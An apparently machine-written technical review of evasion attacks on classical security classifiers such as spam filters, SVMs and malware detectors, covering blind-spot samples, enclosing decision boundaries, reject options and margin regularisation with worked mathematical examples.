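# Tighter decision boundaries in secure classifiers: protection against blind-spot attacks and the cost in misclassified legitimate samples

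## Blind spots in classifiers, and how errors are measured

A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Examples include spam filters, malware detectors, network intrusion detectors and programs that recognise objects in photographs. In security uses, somebody profits when the classifier is wrong. In an evasion attack, an attacker changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field by Biggio and Roli (2018), traces research on such attacks back to 2004, when the targets were simple spam filters.

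Some defences move the boundary between the classes, either to fit the training examples more closely or to keep a greater distance from them. This can stop attacks, but it can also make the classifier wrong about more of the inputs that nobody has tampered with.

### Features, scores and the boundary

A spam filter first turns each email into a list of numbers, its features. In the filter that Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, use as a worked example, each feature stands for one word and equals 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. With $n$ words in the dictionary, every email becomes a point in an $n$-dimensional feature space. Training gives each word a weight $w_i$, and the filter adds up the weights of the words present:

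$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + w_0$$

The function $g$ is the discriminant function, here a score for the malicious class, and the constant $w_0$ is the bias. The filter labels an email harmless when $g(x)$ is below zero and spam otherwise. The decision boundary is the surface where $g(x) = 0$.

Suppose "winner" has a weight of 2, "free" a weight of 1.5, and the bias is −1. An email with both words scores 2.5 and counts as spam. If "meeting" has a weight of −1.2 and "thesis" −1.8, a spammer who adds those two words lowers the score to −0.5, and the email gets through with its offer unchanged.

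Much of the early research on evasion used the support vector machine (SVM). In its simplest form, an SVM has the same kind of score as this filter. Many flat boundaries may separate two groups of points, and the SVM picks the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. When the groups overlap, some points must violate the margin. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) write the training problem as minimising $\frac{1}{2}w^\top w + C\sum_i \xi_i$. The first term is small when the margin is wide, $\xi_i$ measures how far example $i$ violates the margin, and $C$ sets how much those violations count.

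A kernel function, which measures the similarity of two inputs, lets the SVM draw curved boundaries. The score becomes

$$g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k(x, x_i) + b$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for a malicious training example and −1 for a harmless one, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that example, often zero. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is $k(x, x_i) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2)$. It equals 1 where the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for a larger $\gamma$. Each training example therefore raises or lowers the score in its own neighbourhood and has almost no effect elsewhere.

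All of this assumes two-class training, which uses examples of both harmless and malicious inputs. One-class training uses only normal examples, and the resulting detector flags whatever differs from them. In a one-class SVM, the parameter $\nu$ caps the share of training examples that the detector may flag. Some network intrusion detectors use one-class training to catch new kinds of attack. But harmless network traffic can also be unusual, so accurate anomaly detectors often raise many false alarms, as Biggio and colleagues note in their SVM chapter.

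### Why empty regions get a label

Training selects the boundary with the lowest loss, a measure of error on the training data. A region without training data contributes no errors, so the boundary can run through it or around it with practically the same loss. Biggio and Roli call this a simple consequence of the stationarity assumption, which holds that the inputs a classifier receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. The label of an empty region would hardly matter if this assumption held, because almost no inputs would fall there, but an attacker can place them there on purpose.

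Training data covers only a tiny fraction of the possible emails. With a dictionary of 1,000 words, the smallest that Biggio, Fumera and Roli tried, there are $2^{1000}$ possible emails, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. Their training set held 10,000. The 2026 paper *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* still attributes blind spots to this combination of limited data and many dimensions, and to the approximations that learning algorithms make.

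The usual kind of classifier also keeps no record of which inputs are common. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes SVMs, logistic regression and convolutional neural networks as discriminative models, which learn only a decision boundary. Their score indicates which side of the boundary an input is on, but not whether similar inputs have occurred before.

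The label of a region far from the data then depends on the form of the score. The linear spam filter applies the same weights everywhere, so an email stuffed with good words from a dozen unrelated subjects can score as more legitimate than any real email. In a two-class SVM with an RBF kernel, every kernel term is close to zero far from the data, so $g(x)$ is close to $b$ and the sign of $b$ decides the label there.

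Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, almost always make high-confidence predictions far from their training data. A lemma in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains why. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. When an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $t$, a single linear piece eventually applies, and the class scores take the form $tVx + a$, with a fixed matrix $V$ and a fixed vector $a$. Any difference between two entries of $Vx$ is multiplied by $t$, so the gap between the scores keeps growing. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, converts this growing gap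 into a probability that approaches 100%. Pixel values have a maximum, so images cannot be scaled up without limit, and for them the argument suggests a risk of overconfidence but does not prove it.

### Blind-spot samples and indistinguishable samples

Biggio, Corona and colleagues demonstrated an early attack through an empty region in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013). They trained a linear SVM on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 step by step to lower its score. The SVM reliably classified the altered image as a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. When they added a term to the attack that rewarded closeness to real 7s, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

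In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, a study of the iCub humanoid robot, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) distinguish blind-spot samples from indistinguishable ones. A blind-spot sample fools the classifier while lying far from all training data. An indistinguishable sample has features that match those of real samples of another class.

Changing the classifier alone can stop only blind-spot samples. A classifier receives only the features of an input, so if an attack and a genuine 7 have the same features, every rule gives both the same answer, and a boundary that excludes the attack also excludes the genuine 7. Blind-spot samples don't share their features with genuine inputs. A rule that rejects everything in their region therefore rejects few legitimate inputs, provided that unmanipulated inputs seldom fall there. A classifier with a reject option applies such a rule by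 naming a class only if the highest class score passes a threshold. Melis and colleagues accordingly treat blind spots as a weakness of the classification algorithm, and indistinguishable samples as a weakness of the features, which only different features can repair.

An attack can change from one kind to the other as the attacker alters a sample more heavily. The sample may leave its own class, cross empty space and end up among the training samples of another class. A defence that closes off the empty space forces the attacker to reach those training samples, which is not always possible. As Biggio and colleagues point out in the evasion paper, a malicious PDF file still has to contain a working exploit, so it may be unable to imitate a harmless file completely.

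Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) use the term "blind-spot attack" differently in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. Their attack starts from a valid image that the model classifies correctly but that lies far from the training data, such as a digit with slightly altered contrast. A small further change then causes the error. They place the starting image in the blind spot, while Melis and colleagues place the finished attack there.

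### The evasion problem

The attacker starts with a malicious input $x^0$ and wants the version with the lowest malicious score that is still within reach:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

The distance $d$ represents the attacker's effort or the damage to the message, and $d_{\max}$ is the perturbation budget. A careful attacker lowers the score as far as the budget allows, because a sample scoring just below zero would evade the classifier but be caught after a small shift of the threshold. With more than two classes, the attacker raises the score of a wrong class relative to that of the true class.

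Biggio and colleagues solve the problem by gradient descent. The attack computes the direction in which the score falls fastest, takes a small step that way, moves back to the edge of the budget if the step went outside it, and repeats until the score stops falling. A simpler method works for the word-based spam filter. The attack sorts the words by the size of their weights, then inserts good words and obfuscates bad ones in that order until the budget runs out.

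The choice of distance determines which changes count as small. The $\ell_1$ distance is the sum of the sizes of all changes, and the $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of their squares. Changing one feature by 10 gives a distance of 10 under both, but changing a hundred features by 1 each gives 100 under $\ell_1$ and 10 under $\ell_2$. A limit on $\ell_1$ distance therefore leads to sparse attacks, which make a few large changes, whereas a limit on $\ell_2$ distance allows dense attacks, which alter every feature slightly. In an image, sparse changes look like scattered specks and dense changes like a faint blur. A third distance, $\ell_\infty$, is the size of the largest single change, and limiting it also permits dense attacks.

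An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier (NIST's term is "white-box") can compute $g$ exactly. An attacker with limited knowledge can collect separate data, train a substitute classifier and attack that, and the resulting samples often fool the real classifier too. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, attacks using substitutes trained on 100 files, a fifth of the size of the original training set, succeeded almost as often as attacks with full knowledge. An adaptive attack takes account of the defence, for instance by including the reject option in the score it optimises. NIST counts this as part of the white-box setting.

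### Measures of error

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of harmless inputs that a filter flags as malicious |
| Detection rate at a fixed false positive rate | Share of malicious inputs that a filter catches at the threshold giving that false positive rate |
| False rejection rate | Share of unmanipulated inputs that a reject option refuses |
| Clean accuracy | Share of unmanipulated test inputs with the right label |
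| Robust accuracy | Share of test inputs that keep the right label under attack within a stated budget |
| Security evaluation curve | Plot of performance against a growing perturbation budget |

A detection rate means little on its own, because a filter could detect every attack by flagging every sample. Researchers therefore measure it at a fixed false positive rate, which is usually low. In spam filtering, for example, losing a real email does much more harm than letting a spam message in. The PDF study fixed the rate at 0.5%. Each of its test sets had about 250 harmless files, so this allowed roughly one false positive per test set, though averaging over five splits of the data made the measurement somewhat more reliable.

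A reject option creates a similar difficulty, because a classifier that answers only the easiest tenth of its inputs can be almost perfect on those. Accuracy therefore has to be reported with the share of inputs the classifier answers, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) describes the two as a joint measure. A refusal counts as a success for the defence if the input was attacked, but counts against it if the input was unmanipulated.

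Robust accuracy can be far below clean accuracy. For early networks trained on attacked examples, Zhang and colleagues cite a fall from about 98% to 88% on handwritten digits under the best attack then known. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a simple attack cut accuracy from 87% to less than 50%. Each robust figure holds for only one attack budget, which is why researchers plot a whole curve. Biggio, Fumera and Roli compared eight spam filters that performed almost equally well on unaltered email. Under attack their performance diverged, and the logistic regression filter with 20,000 words held up best. But once 30 to 50 words were changed, depending on the filter, every spam message in the test got through.

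"Legitimate sample" has two senses in this literature. Biggio and colleagues, writing about spam filtering, use "legitimate" for the harmless class. Melis and colleagues, who study robot vision, use it for any input that nobody has manipulated. Ordinary spam, sent without any attempt to fool the filter, is malicious in the first sense but legitimate in the second. For a spam filter, misclassified legitimate samples are false positives. An object recogniser has no harmless class, so its misclassified legitimate samples are unmanipulated images that it mislabels or refuses to classify.

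### Two effects on the boundary

Biggio and Roli identify two main effects of defences on decision boundaries. Retraining on simulated attacks and rejecting inputs far from the training data both work mainly against blind-spot samples, and may make the decision regions enclose the training classes more tightly. Regularisation, which penalises the classifier's weights during training, can instead produce a noise-specific margin. This is a gap between the classes shaped to resist one kind of change to the input, such as a few large changes or many small ones.

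They say that with tighter enclosure, the designer may have to trade security against the number of unmanipulated samples that the classifier gets wrong. They hedge this claim with "may" and support it with the robot study and a drawing of three classes in two dimensions. The earlier evasion paper contains a similar conjecture: "improving security probably must be balanced with a higher FP rate", where FP stands for false positives. The survey mentions no such trade-off for noise-specific margins. But reshaping a margin also moves the boundary, which changes the label of any unmanipulated sample between its old and new positions. This can correct errors or introduce them.

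## Geometry: what tightening the boundary around a class gains and costs

The conjecture that better security probably increases false positives dates from 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015) gave a supporting argument in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*. They compared a filter's errors before and after an attack and concluded that a boundary drawn closely around the legitimate class should stop many attacks while slightly increasing false positives.

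### The risk argument

Let $f$ be a trained filter, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. The risk $R(f)$ is the expected loss, here simply the error rate. An attacker replaces each malicious sample $x$ with an altered version $a(x)$ and leaves legitimate samples alone. The attack therefore adds

$$R_{\text{ts}}(f) - R_{\text{tr}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(y, f(a(x))) - \ell(y, f(x))\right]$$

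to the risk. For legitimate samples the two terms cancel, so the whole increase comes from malicious samples that now get through. Biggio and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature. The original filter flags everything above zero and makes no errors. The attack shifts the malicious samples towards the legitimate ones, and some of them drop below zero. Lowering the threshold catches most of these and flags only the thin edge of the legitimate distribution.

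The same reasoning works for any region $A$ that the filter currently labels legitimate. Suppose a share $\pi$ of all inputs is malicious, $P_L(A)$ is the share of legitimate samples that fall in $A$, and $Q(A)$ is the share of malicious samples that land there after the attack. Relabelling $A$ as malicious lowers the error rate when

$$\pi\, Q(A) > (1-\pi)\, P_L(A)$$

If one input in ten is malicious and $A$ holds 0.1% of the legitimate samples, the change reduces total errors once more than 0.9% of the malicious samples land in $A$. If $A$ holds 5% of the legitimate samples, the threshold is 45%. Giving up nearly empty regions therefore misclassifies the fewest legitimate samples.

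This argument depends on three assumptions. Legitimate data must stay fixed, since a new kind of harmless email would also land in a region that used to be empty. Both kinds of error must be equally bad; if losing a real email is ten times worse than admitting a spam message, the right-hand side grows tenfold. The region as a whole must also contain almost no legitimate data. In a space of many features, almost every point has a probability near zero, but a huge region of such points can hold much of the legitimate data.

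The formula also treats $a(x)$ as fixed, whereas real attackers respond to the new boundary. An attacker whose sample is blocked may take another route, so $Q(A)$ overstates the gain unless the other routes are closed or harder. Biggio and colleagues do account for this response in their experiments, where they compute a new attack against each classifier.

They assume only that attacks may appear anywhere with some probability. Anomaly detection has long relied on a similar idea. An appendix to *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that classic methods such as the one-class SVM implicitly treat anomalies as spread evenly over the space. Under that assumption, the best rule accepts a point wherever the density of normal data exceeds some level. The region it accepts has the smallest volume of any region containing the same share of normal data, say 99%. But attackers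 look for the accepted point that is easiest to reach rather than scattering their samples evenly, and a region with a small volume may still have an edge close to where they start.

### How to build an enclosure

The first component is a model of one class alone. A one-class SVM with an RBF kernel gives each selected training example a positive weight, adds up the weighted kernel values and subtracts a positive offset. Near the training data, the sum exceeds the offset and the model accepts the input. Far from the data, every kernel value is close to zero, so the model rejects it. Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD) applies the idea by training a neural network to map normal examples close to one point and using the distance from that point as the anomaly score. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) connects this method to a family of density estimators whose natural anomaly score,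 $-\ln p(x)$, rises as an input becomes less probable.

Such models enclose a class because the probability they assign to class membership falls as a point moves away from the known data into open space. Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014) named this property "compact abating probability" in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*. Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into known classes when some inputs belong to none of them.

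Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open World Recognition*, give open space an exact definition. Draw a ball of radius $r$ around every known training example, and one large ball $S_o$ around all of them. Open space $O$ is the part of $S_o$ outside the small balls. With a recognition function $f_y$ for class $y$, the open-space risk is

$$R_O(f_y) = \frac{\int_O f_y(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f_y(x)\,dx}$$

If $f_y$ is 1 where the classifier accepts the class and 0 elsewhere, the open-space risk is the fraction of the accepted volume that lies far from any example. For a flat boundary, this fraction approaches 1 as $S_o$ grows, because the classifier accepts half of the space. Training minimises the open-space risk plus a weighted term for errors on the training data.

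The last ingredient is the threshold of the reject option. Melis and colleagues set it at zero, with one SVM score $f_k$ for each object class:

$$c^* = \arg\max_k f_k(x), \quad \text{only if } f_{c^*}(x) > 0$$

Shifting the biases of the SVMs makes the rule stricter or looser, and a stricter rule refuses more unmanipulated images along with the attacks.

Bendale and Boult prove that thresholding a weighted sum of fading scores can make open-space risk as low as the designer likes. They add that, at the extreme, a threshold giving zero risk may leave little or no ability to recognise new examples of the class. A reject option doesn't guarantee that the boundary encloses the class. For instance, rejecting the inputs closest to a flat boundary still leaves an infinite accepted region on each side. Thresholding softmax probabilities doesn't help either, since these can be close to 1 far from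 the data.

Cruz, Coleman and colleagues (2017), in *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization*, measured how enclosing classes affects accuracy on KDDCUP'99, an old dataset of network connections. They compared an ordinary RBF SVM with the W-SVM, which combines a one-class model with a two-class SVM so that the probability of every class falls to zero far from its training data. Without a reject option, the ordinary SVM labelled 91.1% of the test connections correctly and the W-SVM 90.1%, a gap they attribute partly to differences in the software. With a reject option, both reached 91.5%. Because known types dominated the test set, they also varied the weight of the unknown types, and the W-SVM did better once these counted for about 7% of the score. However, the unknown types were new attacks that nobody had optimised to fall inside the boundary.

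A one-class model of legitimate data makes no use of known attack samples. Biggio and colleagues (2015) therefore combined a two-class classifier with two one-class models, one for each class. Another one-class model, trained only on legitimate samples, turns the three scores into a decision. In their tests on spam and PDF malware, this combination kept most of the two-class classifier's accuracy and performed better under attack.

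### The sign of the bias decides which class is enclosed

A two-class SVM with an RBF kernel also has fading kernel terms, but it may enclose the wrong class. Take a filter with one feature, a legitimate training example at 0 and a malicious one at 4, with weights of −1 and +1 and $\gamma = 0.5$:

$$g(x) = e^{-(x-4)^2/2} - e^{-x^2/2} + b$$

The filter flags an input as malicious when its score is positive. With $b = 0.1$, it accepts only inputs between about −2.15 and 1.82 and flags everything else. With $b = -0.1$, it flags only inputs between about 2.18 and 6.15, so an attacker can evade the filter by moving an input far enough in either direction, without imitating anything legitimate.

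As the kernel terms fade, the score approaches $b$. A positive $b$ makes the distant region malicious and encloses the legitimate class, while a negative $b$ encloses the malicious class. If $b$ is exactly zero, the outcome depends on the training data. In *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) state a theorem for classifiers whose positive side is the class of interest, which says that the accepted open space is bounded if and only if the bias is negative. The sign is the reverse of the filter's because a positive score means acceptance in their classifier. Some software, including LibSVM, subtracts a constant $\rho$ where these formulas add $b$, so $\rho$ has the opposite sign to $b$.

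The theorem adds a condition to the robot defence. Melis and colleagues count RBF SVMs in general as compact abating probability models, but the rejection rule is sure to reject samples far from the training data only if every class score has a negative bias. Mendes Júnior and colleagues found negative biases in most SVMs that they trained to separate one class from all the others, where the many negative examples tend to surround the positive ones. When they trained one class against a single other class, only about half of the biases were negative. A spam filter resembles this second case, so its designer cannot assume that the bias will be negative.

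To force the sign of the bias, they add a term $\lambda b$ to the quantity that training minimises and discard any setting that leaves the bias at zero or above. Operators can later undo this by changing the threshold. A filter that flags an input only when $g(x) \geq t$ behaves like one with bias $b - t$, so if operators raise $t$ above $b$ to reduce false positives, the distant region is classified as legitimate again. In the small example above, a threshold of 0.2 is enough.

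### An incorrect bound on how fast the score can fall

Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, tried to bound how far an attacker can lower a kernel score by moving from $x$ to $x'$. The weights $\alpha_i$ here include their signs, positive for malicious training examples and negative for legitimate ones. The drop is

$$\Delta g = \sum_i \alpha_i \left(k(x, x_i) - k(x', x_i)\right)$$

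Russu considers kernels of the form $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x - x_i\rVert_p^p)$. With $p = 1$ this is the Laplacian kernel, which uses the $\ell_1$ distance, and with $p = 2$ it is the RBF kernel, which uses the squared $\ell_2$ distance. The argument begins with

$$k(x', x_i) \geq e^{-\gamma \lVert x' - x\rVert_p^p}\, k(x, x_i)$$

and substitutes this into the sum to get

$$\Delta g \leq \left(1 - e^{-\gamma\lVert x' - x\rVert_p^p}\right)\sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

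The first inequality depends on the triangle inequality, which holds for the $\ell_1$ distance but not for squared distances. Suppose the training example is at 0, $x$ is at 1 and $x'$ is at 2. The squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4. With $\gamma = 1$, the left side of the first inequality is $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$ and the right side is $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, so the inequality fails for the RBF kernel.

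The substitution causes a second error, which affects both kernels. Every legitimate support vector has a negative weight, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. For example, with the Laplacian kernel and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier could have a malicious support vector at 0 with weight +1 and a legitimate one at 1 with weight −1. An attacker who moves from 0 to 1 lowers the score by 1.26, but Russu's formula gives a maximum drop of 0.40.

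A correct version for the Laplacian kernel uses the absolute weights:

$$\Delta g \leq \left(1 - e^{-\gamma \lVert x' - x\rVert_1}\right)\sum_i |\alpha_i|$$

For malicious examples, this follows from the original steps. For legitimate ones, the triangle inequality with $x$ and $x'$ exchanged shows that each kernel value can rise by at most the same factor. In the example, the corrected bound is 1.26, which equals the actual drop. The RBF kernel's slope never exceeds $\sqrt{2\gamma/e}$, so a valid bound for that kernel is $\Delta g \leq \sqrt{2\gamma/e}\,\lVert x' - x\rVert_2 \sum_i |\alpha_i|$.

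Some of Russu's advice still holds after the correction. If the weights stay the same, a smaller $\gamma$ limits how quickly the score can fall. Smaller weights on malicious examples also limit the fall. The suggestion that larger weights on legitimate examples might reduce the drop further is no longer supported, because in the corrected bound they increase it. Russu had already warned against drawing general conclusions from the formula. The correction does not affect the limit $g(x') \to b$, which follows directly from the definition of the kernel.

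A smaller $\gamma$ makes the score change more slowly, but it also encloses the legitimate data more loosely, which neither bound captures. In the one-feature filter with $b = 0.1$, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.125 moves the left edge of the accepted region from −2.15 to −4.29. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, report that unequal error costs and adjusted kernel parameters can enclose the legitimate data better. Whether they do so on a given problem must be tested experimentally, because the bound does not determine this.

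### A worked example in two dimensions

A case simple enough to calculate exactly shows what an enclosure buys. Let the legitimate samples follow a standard Gaussian distribution in two features, centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A malicious sample sits at (6, 0). A linear filter flags a sample when

$$x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 > 3$$

For legitimate samples the left side has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$, so the filter flags about 0.4% of them.

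Because the weight on $x_2$ is negative, the attacker can bring the score below 3 by raising $x_2$ alone to just above 6, and the sample passes. It then lies near (6, 6), about 8.5 standard deviations from the centre, where legitimate samples almost never occur. This is a blind-spot attack, like adding good words to an email.

If a circle of radius $r$ around the centre replaces the line and everything outside it is flagged, the classifier rejects a share $e^{-r^2/2}$ of legitimate samples. A sample with $x_1 = 6$ stays outside any circle of radius less than 6, whatever its $x_2$, so the attack through $x_2$ fails. An attacker who can change both features takes the straight path to the edge of the circle, which has length $6 - r$.

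| Rule | Legitimate samples rejected | Change needed if both features can move | Change needed if only $x_2$ can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if $x_1 - 0.5x_2 > 3$ | 0.4% | 2.68 | 6 |
| Circle, $r = 3.35$ | 0.4% | 2.65 | Impossible |
| Circle, $r = 3.03$ | 1% | 2.97 | Impossible |
| Circle, $r = 2.45$ | 5% | 3.55 | Impossible |
| Circle, $r = 2.15$ | 10% | 3.85 | Impossible |

When the circle and the line reject the same share of legitimate samples, the circle gives no extra protection against an unrestricted attacker, who must change a sample by 2.65 to evade the circle and 2.68 to evade the line. Against an attacker who can only change $x_2$, the loosest circle in the table protects as well as the tightest. Enclosing the class therefore helps when the attacker is restricted in what they can change, and most of that benefit comes from rejecting the first fraction of a percent of legitimate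 samples.

Each further tightening of the circle adds less distance. Near a rejection rate of 1%, rejecting one more percentage point of samples adds roughly 0.3 units. Near 5% it adds 0.08, and near 10% less than 0.05. Going from 1% to 10% rejects ten times as many legitimate samples and lengthens the attacker's path by 30%.

Restricting what an attacker can change helps the defender only if it keeps the attacker away from the legitimate samples, as fixing $x_1 = 6$ did. An attacker who can change only $x_1$ must lower it by 3 to pass the line, but by only 2.97 to enter the 1% circle. PDF malware is close to the case with $x_1$ fixed, because attackers can add objects to a file much more easily than they can remove them without breaking it.

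A better line would also have stopped the attack through $x_2$. A filter that flags $x_1 > 2.68$ ignores $x_2$, has the same false positive rate of 0.4% and forces the unrestricted attacker to move 3.32. This is farther than the circle does, because all of the line's false positives fall on the side where the attack begins. The circle protects every side equally, which is less effective against a known attack but useful if the attack might start at (0, 6) or (−6, 0), where this line would miss it.

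### What changes in 100 dimensions

If we add 98 more features, each with the same standard Gaussian distribution among legitimate samples, the squared distance of a legitimate sample from the centre follows a chi-square distribution with 100 degrees of freedom and a mean of 100. Spheres that reject 1%, 5% and 10% of legitimate samples have radii of 11.65, 11.15 and 10.89. Most legitimate samples lie in a shell about 10 units from the centre, and fewer than 0.5% lie within 8.2 units of it.

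The malicious sample at (6, 0, …, 0) is now well inside all these spheres, so it passes unchanged. A more realistic malicious sample has a first feature near 6 and ordinary variation in the other 99. Its squared distance from the centre averages 136, almost exactly the squared radius of the 1% sphere, so that sphere misses about half of such samples even without an attack. The 5% sphere misses just over a quarter and the 10% sphere about a sixth. In two dimensions, the 1% circle would miss fewer than one in 500. The original linear filter doesn't use the new features, so it still catches 99.6% of these samples, and a sample at (6, 0, …, 0) must still change by 2.68 to evade it.

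The sphere also no longer stops attackers who can change only some features. Suppose an attacker must keep the first feature at 6 but can change all the others. In two dimensions, no such change could bring the sample inside either sphere. With more features, a typical sample with the first feature at 6 is already inside the 1% sphere. To enter the 10% sphere, the attacker only has to move the other features about 9% closer to their averages, a total distance of 0.87.

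Kernel scores also separate the classes less well as features are added. In two dimensions, the squared distance averages 4 between two legitimate samples and 40 between a legitimate and a malicious one. With $\gamma = 1/4$, these distances give kernel values of 0.37 and 0.00005. In 100 dimensions, the averages are 200 and 236, and a kernel scaled to match, with $\gamma = 1/200$, gives 0.37 and 0.31. The difference in one feature is small compared with the ordinary variation in the other 99. This fits Biggio and colleagues' warning that one-class classifiers can lose much accuracy when there are many features.

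Designers can reduce the number of features before they draw the enclosure, but the result depends on which features they keep. In this example, malicious and legitimate samples differ only in the first feature, so keeping that feature alone would restore the clear separation, and dropping it would let the attacker through. Bendale and Boult prove that if the enclosure has zero open-space risk in the reduced space, it also has zero risk in the original space. If some risk remains, however, it can grow exponentially with the number of features dropped.

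## Mathematics of margins shaped to one kind of noise

A linear filter cannot enclose a class because its boundary is flat and infinite. Training can still make the filter harder to evade by changing how it distributes weight among features. The best distribution depends on whether attackers make a few large changes or many small ones.

### How far an attack can move a linear score

Suppose an attacker subtracts a vector $\delta$ from a malicious sample $x$. A linear score $g(x) = w^\top x + b$ then falls by $w^\top \delta$. Russu gives two limits on this fall:

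$$w^\top \delta \leq \lVert w \rVert_2\, \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \qquad\qquad w^\top \delta \leq \lVert w \rVert_\infty\, \lVert \delta \rVert_1$$

The limit on the left, which applies to dense attacks, is the length of the weight vector times the length of the change. An attacker reaches it by changing each feature in proportion to its weight. The limit on the right applies to sparse attacks and uses the largest absolute weight, $\lVert w \rVert_\infty$. An attacker reaches it by putting the entire change into the feature with that weight. If an attacker may instead change every feature by up to a fixed amount, the limit is the sum of the absolute weights, $\lVert w \rVert_1$, times that amount.

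In each case, the norm of the weights is the dual of the norm that measures the attack. The dual norm is the largest change in score that an attack of size 1 can cause:

$$\lVert w \rVert_* = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq 1} w^\top \delta$$

The smallest change that brings a malicious sample to the boundary has size $g(x) / \lVert w \rVert_*$, where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the dual of the norm used to measure the change. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, while $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are duals of each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this distance as a normalised margin. Multiplying all the weights and the bias by ten makes every score ten times larger but leaves the distance unchanged.

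Suppose two filters each use four features that can take any value. The first has weights (3, 0, 0, 0) and the second has weights (2, 2, 2, 2). Both give a certain malicious sample a score of 6, and both flag samples that score zero or more.

| How the attacker's budget counts changes | Change needed, weights (3, 0, 0, 0) | Change needed, weights (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes ($\ell_1$, sparse) | 6/3 = 2 | 6/2 = 3 |
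| Euclidean length ($\ell_2$, dense) | 6/3 = 2 | 6/4 = 1.5 |
| Largest single change ($\ell_\infty$, dense) | 6/3 = 2 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

The first filter depends on a single feature, so the attacker must lower that feature by 2, however the change is measured. The second filter has no feature that strong, so a sparse attacker must make changes that add up to 3. A dense attacker can lower all four features by 0.75 each, a change with a Euclidean length of only 1.5. The second filter is therefore better against sparse attacks and worse against dense ones, although both filters give the unaltered sample the same score.

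### Training against noise is the same as penalising weights

These limits describe a finished filter. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved a related result about training. An SVM measures its error on a training example by the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y_i g(x_i))$, which is the margin violation $\xi_i$ in the usual SVM formula. Xu and colleagues let an adversary shift the $m$ training examples by $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$ so as to make the total loss as large as possible, with the sizes of all the shifts adding up to at most $c$. Training then means solving

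$$\min_{w,b}\; \max_{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert \leq c}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left(0,\; 1 - y_i\left(w^\top (x_i - \delta_i) + b\right)\right)$$

The theorem states that this problem is equivalent to one without any noise:

$$\min_{w,b}\; c\,\lVert w \rVert_* + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left(0,\; 1 - y_i\left(w^\top x_i + b\right)\right)$$

The proof shows that the two expressions are equal for every choice of $w$ and $b$. First, a shift of size $\lVert \delta_i \rVert$ raises the loss on example $i$ by at most $\lVert w \rVert_* \lVert \delta_i \rVert$. The sizes sum to at most $c$, so the total loss rises by at most $c \lVert w \rVert_*$. Second, the adversary can always achieve this increase. If no flat boundary separates the training classes, every choice of $w$ and $b$ misclassifies at least one example. The loss on that example is already positive, so any further drop in $y_i g(x_i)$ raises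 it by the same amount. The adversary shifts that example alone by the full $c$ in the worst direction, which raises the loss by exactly $c \lVert w \rVert_*$.

The theorem's first condition is therefore that the training data are not linearly separable. For separable data, the penalised problem gives only an upper bound on the worst case, because some classifier may place every example well beyond the margin. Suppose every example has $y_i g(x_i) \geq 3$. The adversary must lower one of these values by more than 2 to cause any loss, so an allowance with $c \lVert w \rVert_* = 2$ causes none, yet the penalty adds 2.

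The noise must also be bounded and symmetric, meaning that it can raise any weighted sum of the features by as much as it can lower it. Attacks on PDF filters violate this condition because they mostly add objects to a file. When features can only increase, only negative weights let the attacker lower the score. Neither filter in the example has a negative weight, so an attacker restricted to additions could not evade either.

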